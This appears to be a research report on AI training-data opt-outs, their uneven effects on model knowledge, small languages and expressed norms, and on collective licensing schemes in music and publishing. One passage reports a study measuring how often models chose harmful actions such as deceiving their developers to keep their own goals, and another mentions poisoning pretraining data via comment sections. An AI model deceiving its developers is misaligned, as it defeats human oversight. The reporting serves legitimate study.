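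Republishing explains part of this resilience. Fan and colleagues searched both datasets for documents that shared a long run of text with a New York Times article. Removing the newspaper's own site and the other refusing sites lowered the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, because other websites had copied the articles. A location-based opt-out leaves those copies in the data, so the newspaper's refusal deprives the developer of little and protects the newspaper less than it might expect.

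Medicine was the exception. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that did not refuse and trained it on another 100 billion. When they included the refused medical sites in this last stage, the model's score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on health and science facts rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding mathematics and science sites instead raised the second score to 45.6, which gives some idea of the noise. In a much shorter run, the medical sites made no consistent difference. The effect is therefore probably real but small, and it may appear only in a well-trained model.

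These results are good evidence that a developer can build a useful general model without the refusing sites, but weaker evidence that nothing is lost by leaving them out. On one of the ten general tests, which offers five answers to each question, all three models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The model trained without refusing sites has a slight lead only because of another test, which has just two possible answers to each question. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points. These models may also be too small to learn some of what a larger model could have learned from the missing sites.

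A larger example is Apertus, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters from Swiss public institutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that when a site opts out, the project also excludes its pages from earlier crawls. This shows that a public body can train a large model while respecting refusals retroactively. The effect of these exclusions on the model's performance wasn't measured, because nobody trained a second Apertus with the excluded sites included.

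The same project also measured how much of an image collection depends on treating silence as permission. One of its collections, MINT-1T, records the address of the page where each picture appeared. Removing pictures from sites known to refuse would discard about 2% of the collection, while keeping only pictures from sites whose robots.txt files the project had on record would discard about 96%. The project chose to remove only the known refusals. Other collections record only the server that stores the picture, so the project could not check them for refusals by site. If the illustrator's fox is in one of those collections, a developer that tries to respect every refusal still cannot find her refusal.

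### From available text to a finished model

All these studies examine websites or public datasets. They cannot show what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains on, because the companies do not publish the full contents of their datasets. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues say they cannot link a site's refusal to its absence from a particular company's data.

After crawling, a developer chooses how much of each kind of text to train on, and those choices can outweigh the refusals. Apertus's developers publish their data mix. Mathematics and code rose from about 15% of the text in the early stages of training version 1.5 to about 41% in the last stage, while the share from the largest collection of general web pages fell from 47.5% to 20.5%. The refusers in Fan and colleagues' data had supplied 8% of the tokens, so a change in the mix like this can matter more than the loss of all their content.

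If a company filters out misinformation or gives licensed newspapers extra weight, the doubling calculated above might not affect its model. If it filters only for fluent writing, the doubling might remain. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by a program, and this text may contain facts from sites that refuse the developer using it.

Blocked content can also enter the training data through chat logs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. If the developer later trains on conversations without removing the text that ChatGPT-User fetched, the model is still trained on the site's content. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

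### Small languages have fewer substitutes

Refusals do little harm to English-language models because many other pages repeat the same facts. In a language with a few million speakers, far fewer pages do, and a handful of organisations may control most of the good writing.

Norway has tested the value of protected works for AI training. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained to the government about AI training and asked for compensation. The culture ministry told the National Library to gather evidence. The library has digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country, and the rights holders agreed to let researchers use protected works for the study.

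de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe the experiment. They built a basic collection of 40 billion words from the web, public documents and older works, and an extended one of 82 billion that added books and newspapers under publishers' control. Those additions came to about 26 billion words, nearly a third of the extended collection. The team then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each, for the same number of steps, and tested both on 28 tasks in Norwegian.

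The model trained with the publishers' works scored 6.7% higher on average. The researchers trained the basic model further on one type of material at a time to find out which works helped.

| Material added to the basic model | Average change |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

Newspapers accounted for most of the gain, the reverse of what Fan and colleagues found in English. But the extended collection was also twice as large, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone. The poor result for fiction partly reflects the tests, since few of them measure storytelling, and the model trained on extra novels wrote the most varied Norwegian.

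The advantage almost vanished when the team started with Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, instead of training one from scratch. A model that has already learned a great deal may gain less from any new text, or Mistral may already have been trained on similar Norwegian material. The researchers couldn't tell, because Mistral's maker has not disclosed its training data.

The consent behind the experiment extended only to research, so the Norwegian public could not use the models trained on the protected works. After the researchers shared their results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements that covered part of the basic collection, and the project had to leave out about a billion words of newspapers before releasing any models. The reduced version performed as well as the original, so this withdrawal did little harm. Losing all 26 billion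 words would do more harm to anyone who wanted to train a Norwegian model from scratch.

Lawenda warns that platforms' defaults also affect how much text in small languages such as Czech, Slovak and Hungarian remains available for training. So far the loss is probably slight, because the refusing Czech sites are mostly online shops, and quality filters may discard many product descriptions anyway. The loss would be far greater if a platform that hosted most of a country's blogs or local news sites refused by default.

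Developers that follow the rules lose the most text, and some of them are the most committed to the language. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) presents a model trained mostly on Polish and English. Its developers exclude any source that reserves its rights in robots.txt, page tags or terms of service, and they remove a source from later versions if the rights holder objects after collection. A foreign company that checks only robots.txt keeps text that the Polish team leaves out.

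So far, the smallest languages do not seem to lose the largest share of their text to refusals. *Apertus* (2025) describes the training data for the first Apertus models, where refusals removed a larger share of the English text than of the rest. Most of the losses in other languages were in widely used European ones. This fits Fletcher's finding that publishers outside the richest countries block less. The reason may simply be that few people who write in small languages know they can refuse.

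### Inclusion on a community's own terms

Many speakers of a small language would like AI systems to understand it, provided the community keeps some control and shares in the benefits. None of the common opt-out signals can express these conditions. A community archive can admit one company's crawler and refuse another's, as The Wall Street Journal does, or refuse training altogether, but it can't write in robots.txt that a developer may use its recordings if local schools get the resulting software free.

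Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, sets such conditions. In 2018 it invited people to record themselves reading sentences in te reo Māori, and in ten days it collected about 300 hours of speech, which it used to build its own speech recognition software. Te Hiku shares data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Anyone else who wants to use them needs its permission, and the use has to benefit Māori.

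Te Hiku can insist on these terms because it holds the recordings and did not put them on the open web, so a developer that wants them has to ask. The archive's old newspapers are already online, and crawlers can't interpret a notice with the same conditions. The archive could still keep its unpublished recordings and best transcripts offline and offer them under such a licence. But it would first need the agreement of the families who donated them, whereas Te Hiku asked its speakers at the start.

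The Apertus team took the opposite approach with Romansh, a language spoken in the Swiss canton of Grisons. It gathered about 210 million tokens from local laws, dictionaries, Wikipedia and a bilingual collection, and released them under an open licence that lets anybody train on them if they credit the source. The smallest regional variety, Sutsilvan, accounts for 5.9 million tokens. The open licence makes it easy for developers to include Romansh, but gives its speakers no say in who does so or on what terms.

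Permission also does not guarantee that anyone will use the text. The Apertus team left the Romansh collection and its other specially gathered Swiss material out of the first models to keep the initial training as neutral as possible.

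## Does uneven consent change the norms that models express?

A model's norms are the views and values in its answers to questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. The argument that uneven consent changes them runs as a chain:

1. Some kinds of rights holder refuse AI training much more often than others.
2. The text left for training therefore comes from a different mix of sources.
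3. That mix contains different views and values.
4. Models trained on it give different answers.

Audits of websites provide strong evidence that refusals are uneven. There is less evidence on whether this changes the norms that models express, and most experiments on how training text affects answers do not examine consent.

### State media in the crawl

The mix has changed among state media, the outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Some, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while others, such as Russia's RT, follow the government's line. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb for pages from both kinds. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

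Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out, which is plausible because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. However, they inferred it from page counts, and they acknowledge that other changes in the crawl may affect the trend. They also rated every year's pages by each outlet's status in 2025, when the parent agency of Voice of America counted as controlled. Under the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

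The 93% figure can also mislead, because state media's total share of English pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying each year's total by the share from government-controlled outlets shows that those outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent state outlets fell from 0.22% to little more than 0.01%. So government-controlled media grew only slightly as a share of the crawl, but independent state broadcasters almost vanished from it. Private newspapers, which Li and colleagues did not count, may still cover the same events.

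State media supply a larger share of the text in languages that have little else online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, more than half of them from state-controlled outlets. The figure was 6.8% for Māori and 6.4% for Scottish Gaelic, all from independent broadcasters. A public broadcaster that refused consent could remove several per cent of the web text available for training in a small language.

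### Do the views in the text change?

For American politics, refusals may be large enough to explain most of the change in the data. If refusals removed text at the rates that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot, the ratio of text from sites with one-sided audiences to text from sites with balanced ones would rise by about 14%. In FineWeb, it rose by about 17% between 2020 and 2025. But the calculation assumes that refusing sites are of average size and that nothing else changed.

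Such a change need not push a model left or right, because text from strongly partisan outlets increased on both sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that, compared with balanced text, left-wing text more often uses "immigrant" in the same sentence as "detention", and right-wing text more often uses it in the same sentence as "illegal". A model trained on more of both might be no further left or right on average but still describe immigrants in more partisan terms.

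Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured opinions directly by using language models to classify samples from four English pretraining collections. About 5% of the documents took a political side, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare.

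The four collections had almost the same pattern of opinion, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Their makers had selected and filtered the text differently, so the similarity is a reason to doubt that refusals on today's scale change the general direction of opinion. The strength of opinion varied more. Opinion on free-market economic policy, for example, was about twice as strong in some collections as in others.

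Models' answers matched the positions in their training documents fairly closely, with an average correlation of 0.88. But it covers only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlation does not establish causation.

### Experiments that change the text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect with Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English.

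After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect. This is strong evidence that pretraining text can change political answers, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which such articles are a small part of the mix and don't all come at the end.

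The same team found that state-scripted or state-curated text reaches training data mostly through other people's websites. The team matched 3.1 million documents to such text, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of a public training collection, and only 12% of those documents came from known government or news domains. A developer that excluded every state outlet would keep most of that text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how an AI assistant behaves. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 500 billion tokens each, then had each model choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to keep its own goals.

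| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices on topics the added documents covered | Harmful choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found, plus about 1% on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus about 1% on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering replaced about 9% of the data but changed the answers less than adding 1% of favourable documents did. Refusals are more like filtering because they remove text, but they remove some of the text on many topics instead of nearly all of it on one, so their effect on any particular value is probably smaller. Somebody who floods the web with targeted text might influence a model more than publishers do by withdrawing theirs, although the documents about badly behaved AI had little effect here. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each model, so some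 of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an extreme case, small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers entered a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, one model continued it with the stock antisemitic figure of a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Today's refusals restrict a model's sources far less than this.

### The same question in two languages

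A chatbot can express different norms depending on the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which prompt had produced which answer, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that were not about China, they chose each answer about half the time.

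The team then examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the audit with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

This pattern could exist even if every publisher consented to training, because censorship removes critical text before anyone can crawl it. Language is also hard to separate from other influences. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares the OLMo models' moral answers with their open training data and finds that answers in different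 languages resemble different parts of that data. This resemblance does not establish that those parts of the data caused the answers.

Retrieval can have a similar effect without any training. When Li and colleagues gave models state-media articles to consult about 251 disputed territories, the models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media they had retrieved. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that when users asked AI systems questions in their country's language, 16.7% of citations of that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

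In those local-language answers, AI systems cited state-controlled outlets about as often as the outlets' web traffic would predict, but cited comparable commercial outlets at only 0.61 times the rate predicted by their traffic. Paywalls and blocked crawlers could explain the shortfall, but nobody has tested this.

### What post-training overrides

A pretrained model mostly continues text. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it on examples of good answers. Many then use preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Some also write principles and train the model to follow them.

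Fine-tuning examples can quickly set the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model separately on two popular datasets. Training on real conversations with ChatGPT raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on synthetic instructions made answers in favour of immigration more likely. Standard preference optimisation then changed the model's expressed values little, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually expressed similar values.

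Website owners' refusals have little direct influence on post-training datasets, because the text comes from chatbot users and other models. In the two post-training datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one and 4.46 to one, far higher ratios than in any of the pretraining collections.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how slanted the training data was. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually disagree, and trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers. On the questions covered in training, the models' answers were even more lopsided than the mixture.

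A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, however strong it was. A common form of preference optimisation left most of it in place unless the new examples favoured the other side. These preferences came from earlier fine-tuning, and preferences from pretraining may be easier or harder to remove. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that a model's preferences pass to a second model trained on its output, even when that output contains no explicit questions of opinion.

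Post-training can make a model's answers neutral without removing what it learned earlier. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Given the opening "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the earlier version continued in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the post-trained version described it from outside. Tam also found a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Post-training reduced the spread of 84 prompts along this direction more than fourfold, but the direction remained and could still be used to make the output partisan.

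Pretraining also had effects that lasted through post-training in Tice and colleagues' models. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model given extra stories of badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so adding propaganda to pretraining data doesn't guarantee more of it in a model's answers. The team did not test training on written principles or the heavier post-training now common at the largest developers, which might reduce the differences that pretraining creates.

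Further training can also change how a model treats people with different politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. They then fine-tuned models on 52,304 articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Depending on the text used, fine-tuning could largely erase the difference or even reverse it.

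### Filters, English and who is online

Refusals are only one of the things that determine how much of a group's writing reaches a model. Roughly:

amount in training = text online × share not refused × share that filters keep × weight the developer gives it

These factors multiply, so a modest change in one can cancel a change in another. For example, a filter that kept 57% of balanced text and 50% of one-sided text would undo the 14% shift calculated above.

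Filtering also affects whose writing ends up in training data. *AboutMe* (2024) uses people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to measure whose pages filters keep. Quality and English-language filters favoured some social roles and places over others. The paper also cites an experiment with high school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to accept text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas. It was therefore more likely to discard an article from a poor rural school, even if the student who wrote it was happy for a model to learn from it. According to research summarised in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the word blocklist used for the C4 dataset was more likely to remove text that mentions marginalised groups.

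People who publish nothing online are missing from web training data before any filter or refusal applies. Language causes another large imbalance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 50.5% of the million most visited websites were mainly in English, with Japanese second at 6.2%. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a test in which five GPT models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whichever culture the prompt specified.

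Refusals probably do little to cause that skew. They may reduce it slightly, since they removed a larger share of English text than of text in other languages from the training data for Apertus. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that Chinese models also lean towards American values, and only slightly less when prompted in Chinese. On politically sensitive subjects, however, the law can outweigh the training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict such content.

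### Is a worse mix a reason to override refusals?

Critics of opt-outs argue that refusals give more influence to those who want to be copied, such as governments promoting a message and companies selling a product. Waight and colleagues suggest that state outlets often have no paywall because they face less financial pressure, and warn that governments now have another reason to publish for free. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that outsiders can also plant text in training data through public comment sections. On this view, a newspaper group that refuses protects its income but somewhat harms everybody who uses a chatbot.

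Some people see consent as a right, and they answer that a writer doesn't owe a company free work just because other people's work is worse. When the publishing platform Medium blocked AI crawlers in 2023, it complained that AI companies had "leached value from writers in order to spam internet readers". The developer chooses what to train on and earns money from the result. It can buy licences, exclude known propaganda or, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest, adjust its sampling to make up for uneven refusals.

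This answer rightly makes developers responsible, but it works less well for a small language. If the main broadcaster refuses, a developer can't give more weight to text it doesn't have. Somebody must also decide which sources deserve more weight, and Ceron and colleagues doubt that real political neutrality is possible. They ask developers to document their data instead. The argument from rights is also stronger when authors refuse for themselves than when a platform sets the refusal by default. Still, the harm is so uncertain that it is a better reason for developers to pay for reliable text than for legislators to override refusals.

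### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have followed the effects of refusals all the way to a finished model's norms. Li and colleagues come close, but they tested retrieval and did not train a model on the changed crawl. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without data from refusing sites, but they tested knowledge rather than values.

A full test would start with one set of crawls and build four collections of equal size:

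- one that ignores refusals;
- one without the sites that refuse;
- one without a random selection of sites, matched to the refusers by topic, language and amount of text;
- one in which every kind of site refuses at the same rate.

Comparing the refusers' collection with the random one would separate the effect of who refuses from the effect of losing that kind of text. The collection with equal refusal rates would show how much of the effect comes from unequal rates. Researchers would train several models on each collection, give half of them identical post-training, and ask all of them about politics, morals and disputed facts in several languages. They would need open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because Tam argues that forced choices can make a model look partisan when it would otherwise present both sides.

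Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Three runs for each of the four collections would take 240,000 hours and cost about $480,000, assuming $2 an hour. A public research institute could afford that, but models of this size might not behave like the largest commercial ones.

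## Which collective mechanisms have worked in other fields?

Music, publishing and telemarketing all had to deal with huge numbers of small owners and small uses long before AI companies did. A songwriter, for example, can't visit every bar to check whether it plays her songs, and a bar owner can't negotiate with every songwriter. Some solutions let one organisation license or collect money for everybody, while others let a person refuse hundreds of companies in one step. A fair test of each is whether it gave people with few resources a payment or a choice they could use.

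### One licence for a whole catalogue

Songwriters and publishers join a performing-rights society and authorise it to license public performances of their songs on the radio, at concerts and in bars. A broadcaster or bar buys a blanket licence, which covers every song in the society's catalogue. The fee is usually a flat sum or a percentage of revenue, and does not depend on how much of the catalogue the buyer uses (U.S. Copyright Office, *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations*, 2025). The society works out whose songs were played, deducts its costs and pays its members. Songwriters can leave ASCAP or BMI, the two largest American societies, every two years.

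PRS for Music, the British society, collected £1.24 billion in 2025 and paid out £1.07 billion, according to CISAC's *PRS for Music expands the reach of royalties across the industry*. It paid 4,541 songwriters and composers for the first time, an average of about £430 each. Music Business Worldwide's *The UK's PRS for Music paid out $1.41B to songwriters* reports that more than 37,600 members earned royalties from live performances, for which PRS received over 231,000 setlists. Songwriters who play their own songs in pubs can therefore be paid if someone submits the setlist. Many members still earn nothing in a given distribution. PRS has about 190,000 members, and International Arts Manager's *PRS for Music reports record £274.9 million royalty distribution in 2025* (2025) reports that just over 51,500 were due a payment that December.

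A society that controls most popular songs could charge radio stations almost anything, because they can't do without those songs. ASCAP and BMI have therefore operated since 1941 under consent decrees, which are court-supervised settlements with the US Department of Justice. They must license anyone who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. Music publishers complain that this holds prices down because the societies "lack the ability to say 'no'", as one publisher puts it in Music Business Worldwide's *Sony, Warner Chappell, Concord, Reservoir urge less regulation of PROs*.

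Buyers, by contrast, complain about higher prices. Three new American societies have opened since 2013, and the decrees do not cover them. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) reports that television stations said a fourth society meant paying more for the same songs they had previously licensed from three. Competition gives songwriters a choice of society, but it undoes some of the saving that made blanket licences attractive.

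American collecting societies pay only their members. Groups that commented for the Copyright Office's letter estimated that 45% to 60% of local music creators don't belong to one, and that performers wrote 94% of the songs played in small venues. The second figure comes from a venue association, which has an interest in lower fees. But if the figures are roughly right, many bars pay for blanket licences and the bands that play there get none of the money.

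### Royalties without an owner

Congress allowed songs to be licensed for streaming even if their owners hadn't joined a collective. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a compulsory blanket licence for reproducing and distributing songs through streaming and download services. A service that pays can use any song, and the song's owner can't refuse. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a non-profit organisation, has collected the royalties since January 2021. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the MLC pays its members monthly and charges them nothing because the streaming services cover its costs.

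The licence covers everybody, but the MLC can pay only the owners it can identify. It has to match each recording to a song, then find everyone who owns a share of that song. When the MLC started, streaming services handed over about $424 million in royalties from earlier years that they had failed to match. Much of this money was unmatched because of poor records, so even a songwriter with a popular song could miss out.

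The MLC has since compiled ownership data for more than 53 million works and has over 80,000 members, according to PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026). Songwriters who publish their own work can search its database and claim their songs. The government renewed the MLC's mandate in June 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Periodic Review of the Designations of the Mechanical Licensing Collective*, 2026).

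The rules for unclaimed money matter most to rights holders with poor records. After at least three years, the law lets the MLC divide this money among the owners it has already identified, in proportion to their market share. The largest publishers would receive the most, although they must pass at least half to their songwriters. Publishers also hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board, which oversees the search for missing owners. Critics reasonably see a conflict of interest, because publishers receive more money when those owners aren't found.

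### Norway's licence for people who never joined

Norway's extended collective licences cover rights holders who never joined a collective organisation, but they are not compulsory licences. Each starts as an ordinary agreement between a user and an organisation that represents many rights holders in the field, and the law then extends the agreement to non-members. Kopinor's *Extended collective licence* lists the main uses that Norwegian law allows to be licensed this way, including copying in schools and workplaces and making works available in libraries.

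Kopinor licenses the copying of text and pictures. Its members are 23 organisations of authors and publishers, so individuals join one of those rather than Kopinor itself. Schools, universities, public offices and businesses usually pay according to their number of pupils or employees. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), lists income of 493.5 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $50 million) and running costs of 10.4%.

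Only about a tenth of the money Kopinor paid out in 2025 went to individuals it could identify from records of use. It divided most of the rest among its member organisations, using surveys of what people copy. Grafill, which represents illustrators and graphic designers, received 18.7 million kroner. An illustrator in Norway can benefit from copying that nobody recorded, but how much she receives depends on Grafill's rules. Kopinor also paid 2.9 million kroner to a separate organisation for Sámi rights holders, so a small language community can have its own share.

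The best-known use of the Norwegian system is Bokhylla, "the Bookshelf", an online collection run by the National Library. The library has scanned all its books, and about 400,000 that are still in copyright are available to read online. They were published up to 2005, and readers generally need a Norwegian internet address. Kopinor's *Bokhylla-avtalen (fra 2024)* (2026), the text of the agreement, sets out how it works:

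1. The library pays a lump sum of 24.5 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation. That is about 61 kroner, or $6, per book.
2. Kopinor pays authors and publishers directly where it has enough data, and passes the rest to its member organisations.
3. Any rights holder can ask Kopinor to withdraw a title.
4. If an owner outside Kopinor claims compensation, Kopinor generally covers the claim, so the library takes little financial risk.

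Withdrawing a book takes one email, and Kopinor's *Ny Bokhylla-avtale 2024* names the employee who handles the requests. But when the 2024 agreement added books from 2001 to 2005, authors who had withdrawn earlier titles had to write again to keep the newer ones out. If an author has never heard of the Bookshelf, her books are included by default, much as they are under the EU's opt-out for text and data mining. Unlike under the EU opt-out, the library pays to use them, though she may not receive the money herself.

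In 2025 Kopinor paid individuals 6.8 million kroner from its National Library income, roughly a quarter of the annual fee. Vigdis Moe Skarstein, a former national librarian, says grants are one way authors receive their compensation. If Kopinor can't find or pay someone within three years, it distributes the money collectively.

The library's fee can be set without counting readers. The previous agreement charged for each page online, at 0.36 kroner in 2013, whether or not anyone opened it (Kopinor, 2012). A 2014 report in Dawn found that users had opened 85% of the available books at some point. It attributed the project's success partly to the small number of negotiating parties and partly to the coverage of authors outside Kopinor.

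### Why Google Books failed

Google tried to get similar permission through a court settlement. It had begun scanning library books in 2004 without asking the copyright owners, and the Authors Guild and several publishers sued the next year. In 2008 the two sides proposed a $125 million settlement, and they revised it in 2009. Google would pay at least $60 for each copyrighted book it had already scanned. It could sell access to out-of-print books and would pass 63% of the revenue to rights holders through a new registry.

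The proposed Google Books settlement would have included copyright owners who did nothing. About 6,800 opted out, although Google had scanned more than 12 million books. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He objected that it went well beyond the original dispute about scanning and displaying excerpts, because it would have let Google sell whole books without their owners' permission. It would also have given Google effective control over books whose owners could not be found, since a competitor would have had no comparable licence. Chin thought Congress should decide what to do with such books. He suggested that an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections, but Google considered that unworkable.

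The Bookshelf also treats owners' silence as agreement, but Norway's parliament had passed a law allowing this, and the buyer was a public library with no competitors to shut out. In the American case, two private parties asked a judge to approve terms for millions of absent owners.

Chin's ruling preserved authors' right to be asked, but they received no payment from the case. In 2013, he held that Google's scanning and search excerpts were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The rejected settlement might have left people with few resources better off financially, provided that the registry had found them.

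### A charge on the copying machine

Private copying levies compensate rights holders for home copying, which nobody can track. Most EU countries allow people to copy music, films and articles at home on condition that rights holders receive compensation. Germany introduced the first levy in 1965, on recording equipment. Manufacturers and importers now pay a charge on products such as phones, computers and blank discs, and generally pass it on to buyers. CMOs use surveys to estimate what people copy, then divide the money among their members. Rights holders can't forbid the copying, though they can decline the money.

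VG Wort, the German organisation for writers, pays for articles on the web. A writer or publisher puts an invisible counter on the page, and an article qualifies once it has enough visits in a year, normally 1,500. Writers whose publishers won't install the counter can apply for a separate, lower payment. This is a useful precedent for the illustrator, because VG Wort pays people who do not control the website.

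Levies are easy to collect because only a few hundred companies import or make the devices. It is harder to make them fair to buyers, many of whom never copy anything protected. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that countries cannot charge the levy indiscriminately, for example on equipment that businesses clearly do not use for private copying. Spain began paying compensation from the state budget instead, but the court rejected that system in 2016 because it did not ensure that private copiers bore the cost. Britain introduced an exception for private copying in 2014 without compensating rights holders. The High Court struck it down a year later after musicians' organisations challenged it.

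### Payments for library loans

Public lending right pays authors when libraries lend their books. Britain established it by law in 1979, after authors had campaigned for about 30 years. The government provides the money, so readers still borrow for free. Writers, illustrators, translators, editors and audiobook narrators who live in Britain or the European Economic Area can register books that have an ISBN, according to the British Library's *Public Lending Right (PLR)*.

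Contributors don't have to own the copyright to receive library lending payments. A translator on a flat fee got nothing from the *Bartz* settlement over pirated books, but she can claim a fixed 30% of the lending payments for a printed book. An illustrator agrees a share with the author. Contributors can give up their payments, but they can't stop libraries from lending the books.

The British Library sets the rate per loan so that payments use up the fund. For loans in 2024/25, the rate was 12.40 pence, with a minimum payment of £1 and a maximum of £6,600 per person. An illustrator with a half share in a book borrowed 1,000 times would get £62. In February 2026, the library distributed the money as follows.

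| Payment for 2024/25 | Number of people |
|---|---|
| £5,000 to £6,600 | 311 |
| £2,500 to £4,999.99 | 393 |
| £1,000 to £2,499.99 | 877 |
| £500 to £999.99 | 973 |
| £100 to £499.99 | 3,399 |
| £1 to £99.99 | 19,039 |

Of the 24,992 recipients, 76% got less than £100. The 704 people in the top two bands received at least £2.5 million, or 39% of the £6.54 million paid out. Without the cap, the distribution would be even more unequal. In 2023/24 the cap limited the payments of 206 authors, according to the UK government's *Government response to a consultation on the Public Lending Right* (2025).

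Running the scheme cost about £0.65 million, or 9% of the total budget, according to DCMS's *Annual Libraries Report 2025 to 2026* (2026). The scheme succeeds in paying small sums to thousands of people who could never have negotiated with a library, though few of them could live on the money.

Even here, some authors miss out on payment because they don't know about the scheme or because of problems with paperwork. The fund covers about 53 million loans at 12.40 pence each, but DCMS's *Consultation on the Public Lending Right rate per loan* (2026) gives a total of about 168 million. The rest were presumably of books that no eligible person had registered, or whose authors had reached the cap. The Spinoff reported that New Zealand's National Library told 318 writers they had registered successfully, then told them months later that they had not and would receive nothing.

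Australia pays creators and publishers according to how many copies of their books libraries own, so it needs no loan records. It estimates holdings from a sample of library catalogues, and a book qualifies if libraries hold at least 50 copies. The Public Lending Right Committee's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records A$14.8 million for 7,044 creators and publishers, an average of about A$2,100. The threshold reduces administrative work, but it excludes some authors whom the British scheme would pay a few pounds.

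### Who watches the collecting society?

Members of a CMO have to trust it with money they can't easily trace. Its administrative costs are the simplest thing to check. PRS for Music reports costs of 8% of income in 2025, excluding donations and subsidies, and GEMA, the German music organisation, reports 14.1%. The two may not define costs in the same way, so the gap is weak evidence that PRS is better run.

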